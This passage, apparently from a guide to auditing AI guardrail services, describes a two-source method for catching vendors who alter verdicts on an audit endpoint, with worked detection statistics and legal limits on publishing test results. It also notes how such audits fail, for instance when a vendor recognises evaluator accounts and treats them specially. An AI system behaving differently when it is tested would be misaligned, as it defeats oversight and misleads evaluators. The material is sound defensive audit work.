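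Their two-source audit model adds a second source of data that reflects what the company actually does and that the company can't manipulate. The auditor queries the audit interface, compares a sample of its answers with the second source, and counts the disagreements. The auditor uses one test to decide whether the system is fair and another to decide whether the two sources disagree too often.

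Some disagreement is normal even if the company is honest, because the two sources may record different information or the system may be slightly random. Let p be the share of items on which honest sources agree, and m the share of answers that the company has altered. Then:

expected disagreement = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

For a guardrail, the evaluator can send the same texts to the audit endpoint and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. Suppose repeated calls to the public service give different verdicts 2% of the time, so p is 98%. With 200 texts, the evaluator would expect about four disagreements from an honest vendor and would see eight or more only about 5% of the time. If the vendor altered 5% of the verdicts, the expected disagreement rate would rise to 6.8%, or about 14 texts, and the evaluator would see eight or more about 97% of the time.

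The evaluator must not let the vendor supply the normal rate of disagreement, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company that can influence it can present its manipulation as ordinary noise. In their experiment, the second source didn't record gender, so they inferred it from names with 94.2% accuracy. They detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries. A guardrail test should be easier because both interfaces can receive identical text.

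The method fails if the vendor recognises the evaluator's accounts or prompts on the public service and gives them special treatment there too. A high rate of disagreement between the two interfaces doesn't prove deceit, although Garcia Bourrée and colleagues label such a platform manipulative. The vendor might have updated one interface before the other. The evaluator should ask for both interfaces' version stamps and repeat the comparison before accusing the vendor.

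### What contracts and laws say

Some contracts restrict what an evaluator may publish. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms of service, recorded a clause that prohibits Luma AI's customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about its services. The clause shows that such restrictions exist in the AI industry, but Luma AI doesn't sell guardrails, so it isn't evidence that guardrail vendors use them. An evaluator should read each vendor's terms before starting the study.

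Benchmark owners can also impose restrictions. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing full or partial results from its AILuminate safety tests unless MLCommons has published them as official results. A team that wants to test guardrails with AILuminate prompts should therefore settle the publication rights first.

Searching for harmful outputs also violates developers' usage policies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Safe-harbour promises, which protect good-faith security researchers, may not apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. Non-disclosure agreements can then stop researchers from publishing what they find. These restrictions matter most in step 5, where the evaluator sends harmful requests to a main model and so should get written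 permission from the company that hosts it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies four systemic risks. Waibl and colleagues built three of them into their harm categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They left out the fourth, loss of control, as not applicable to a test of guardrails.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems after release. Facchini points out that such a company may depend on a model that another company can change, and reads the Act as setting no notice period for those changes. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from very large online platforms. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this access covers Google but not moderation services from separate companies, such as Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

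New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and an employer can rely on each result for up to a year. The rule doesn't cover guardrails, and a yearly test would be too infrequent for a service that changes as much as Lakera Guard did in about six months.

Buyers can demand more than the law requires. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that lists attacks every frontier model should withstand, and suggests that governments could require it in public procurement. A public buyer's contract could also require version stamps, same-day notice of changes and the right to publish test results.
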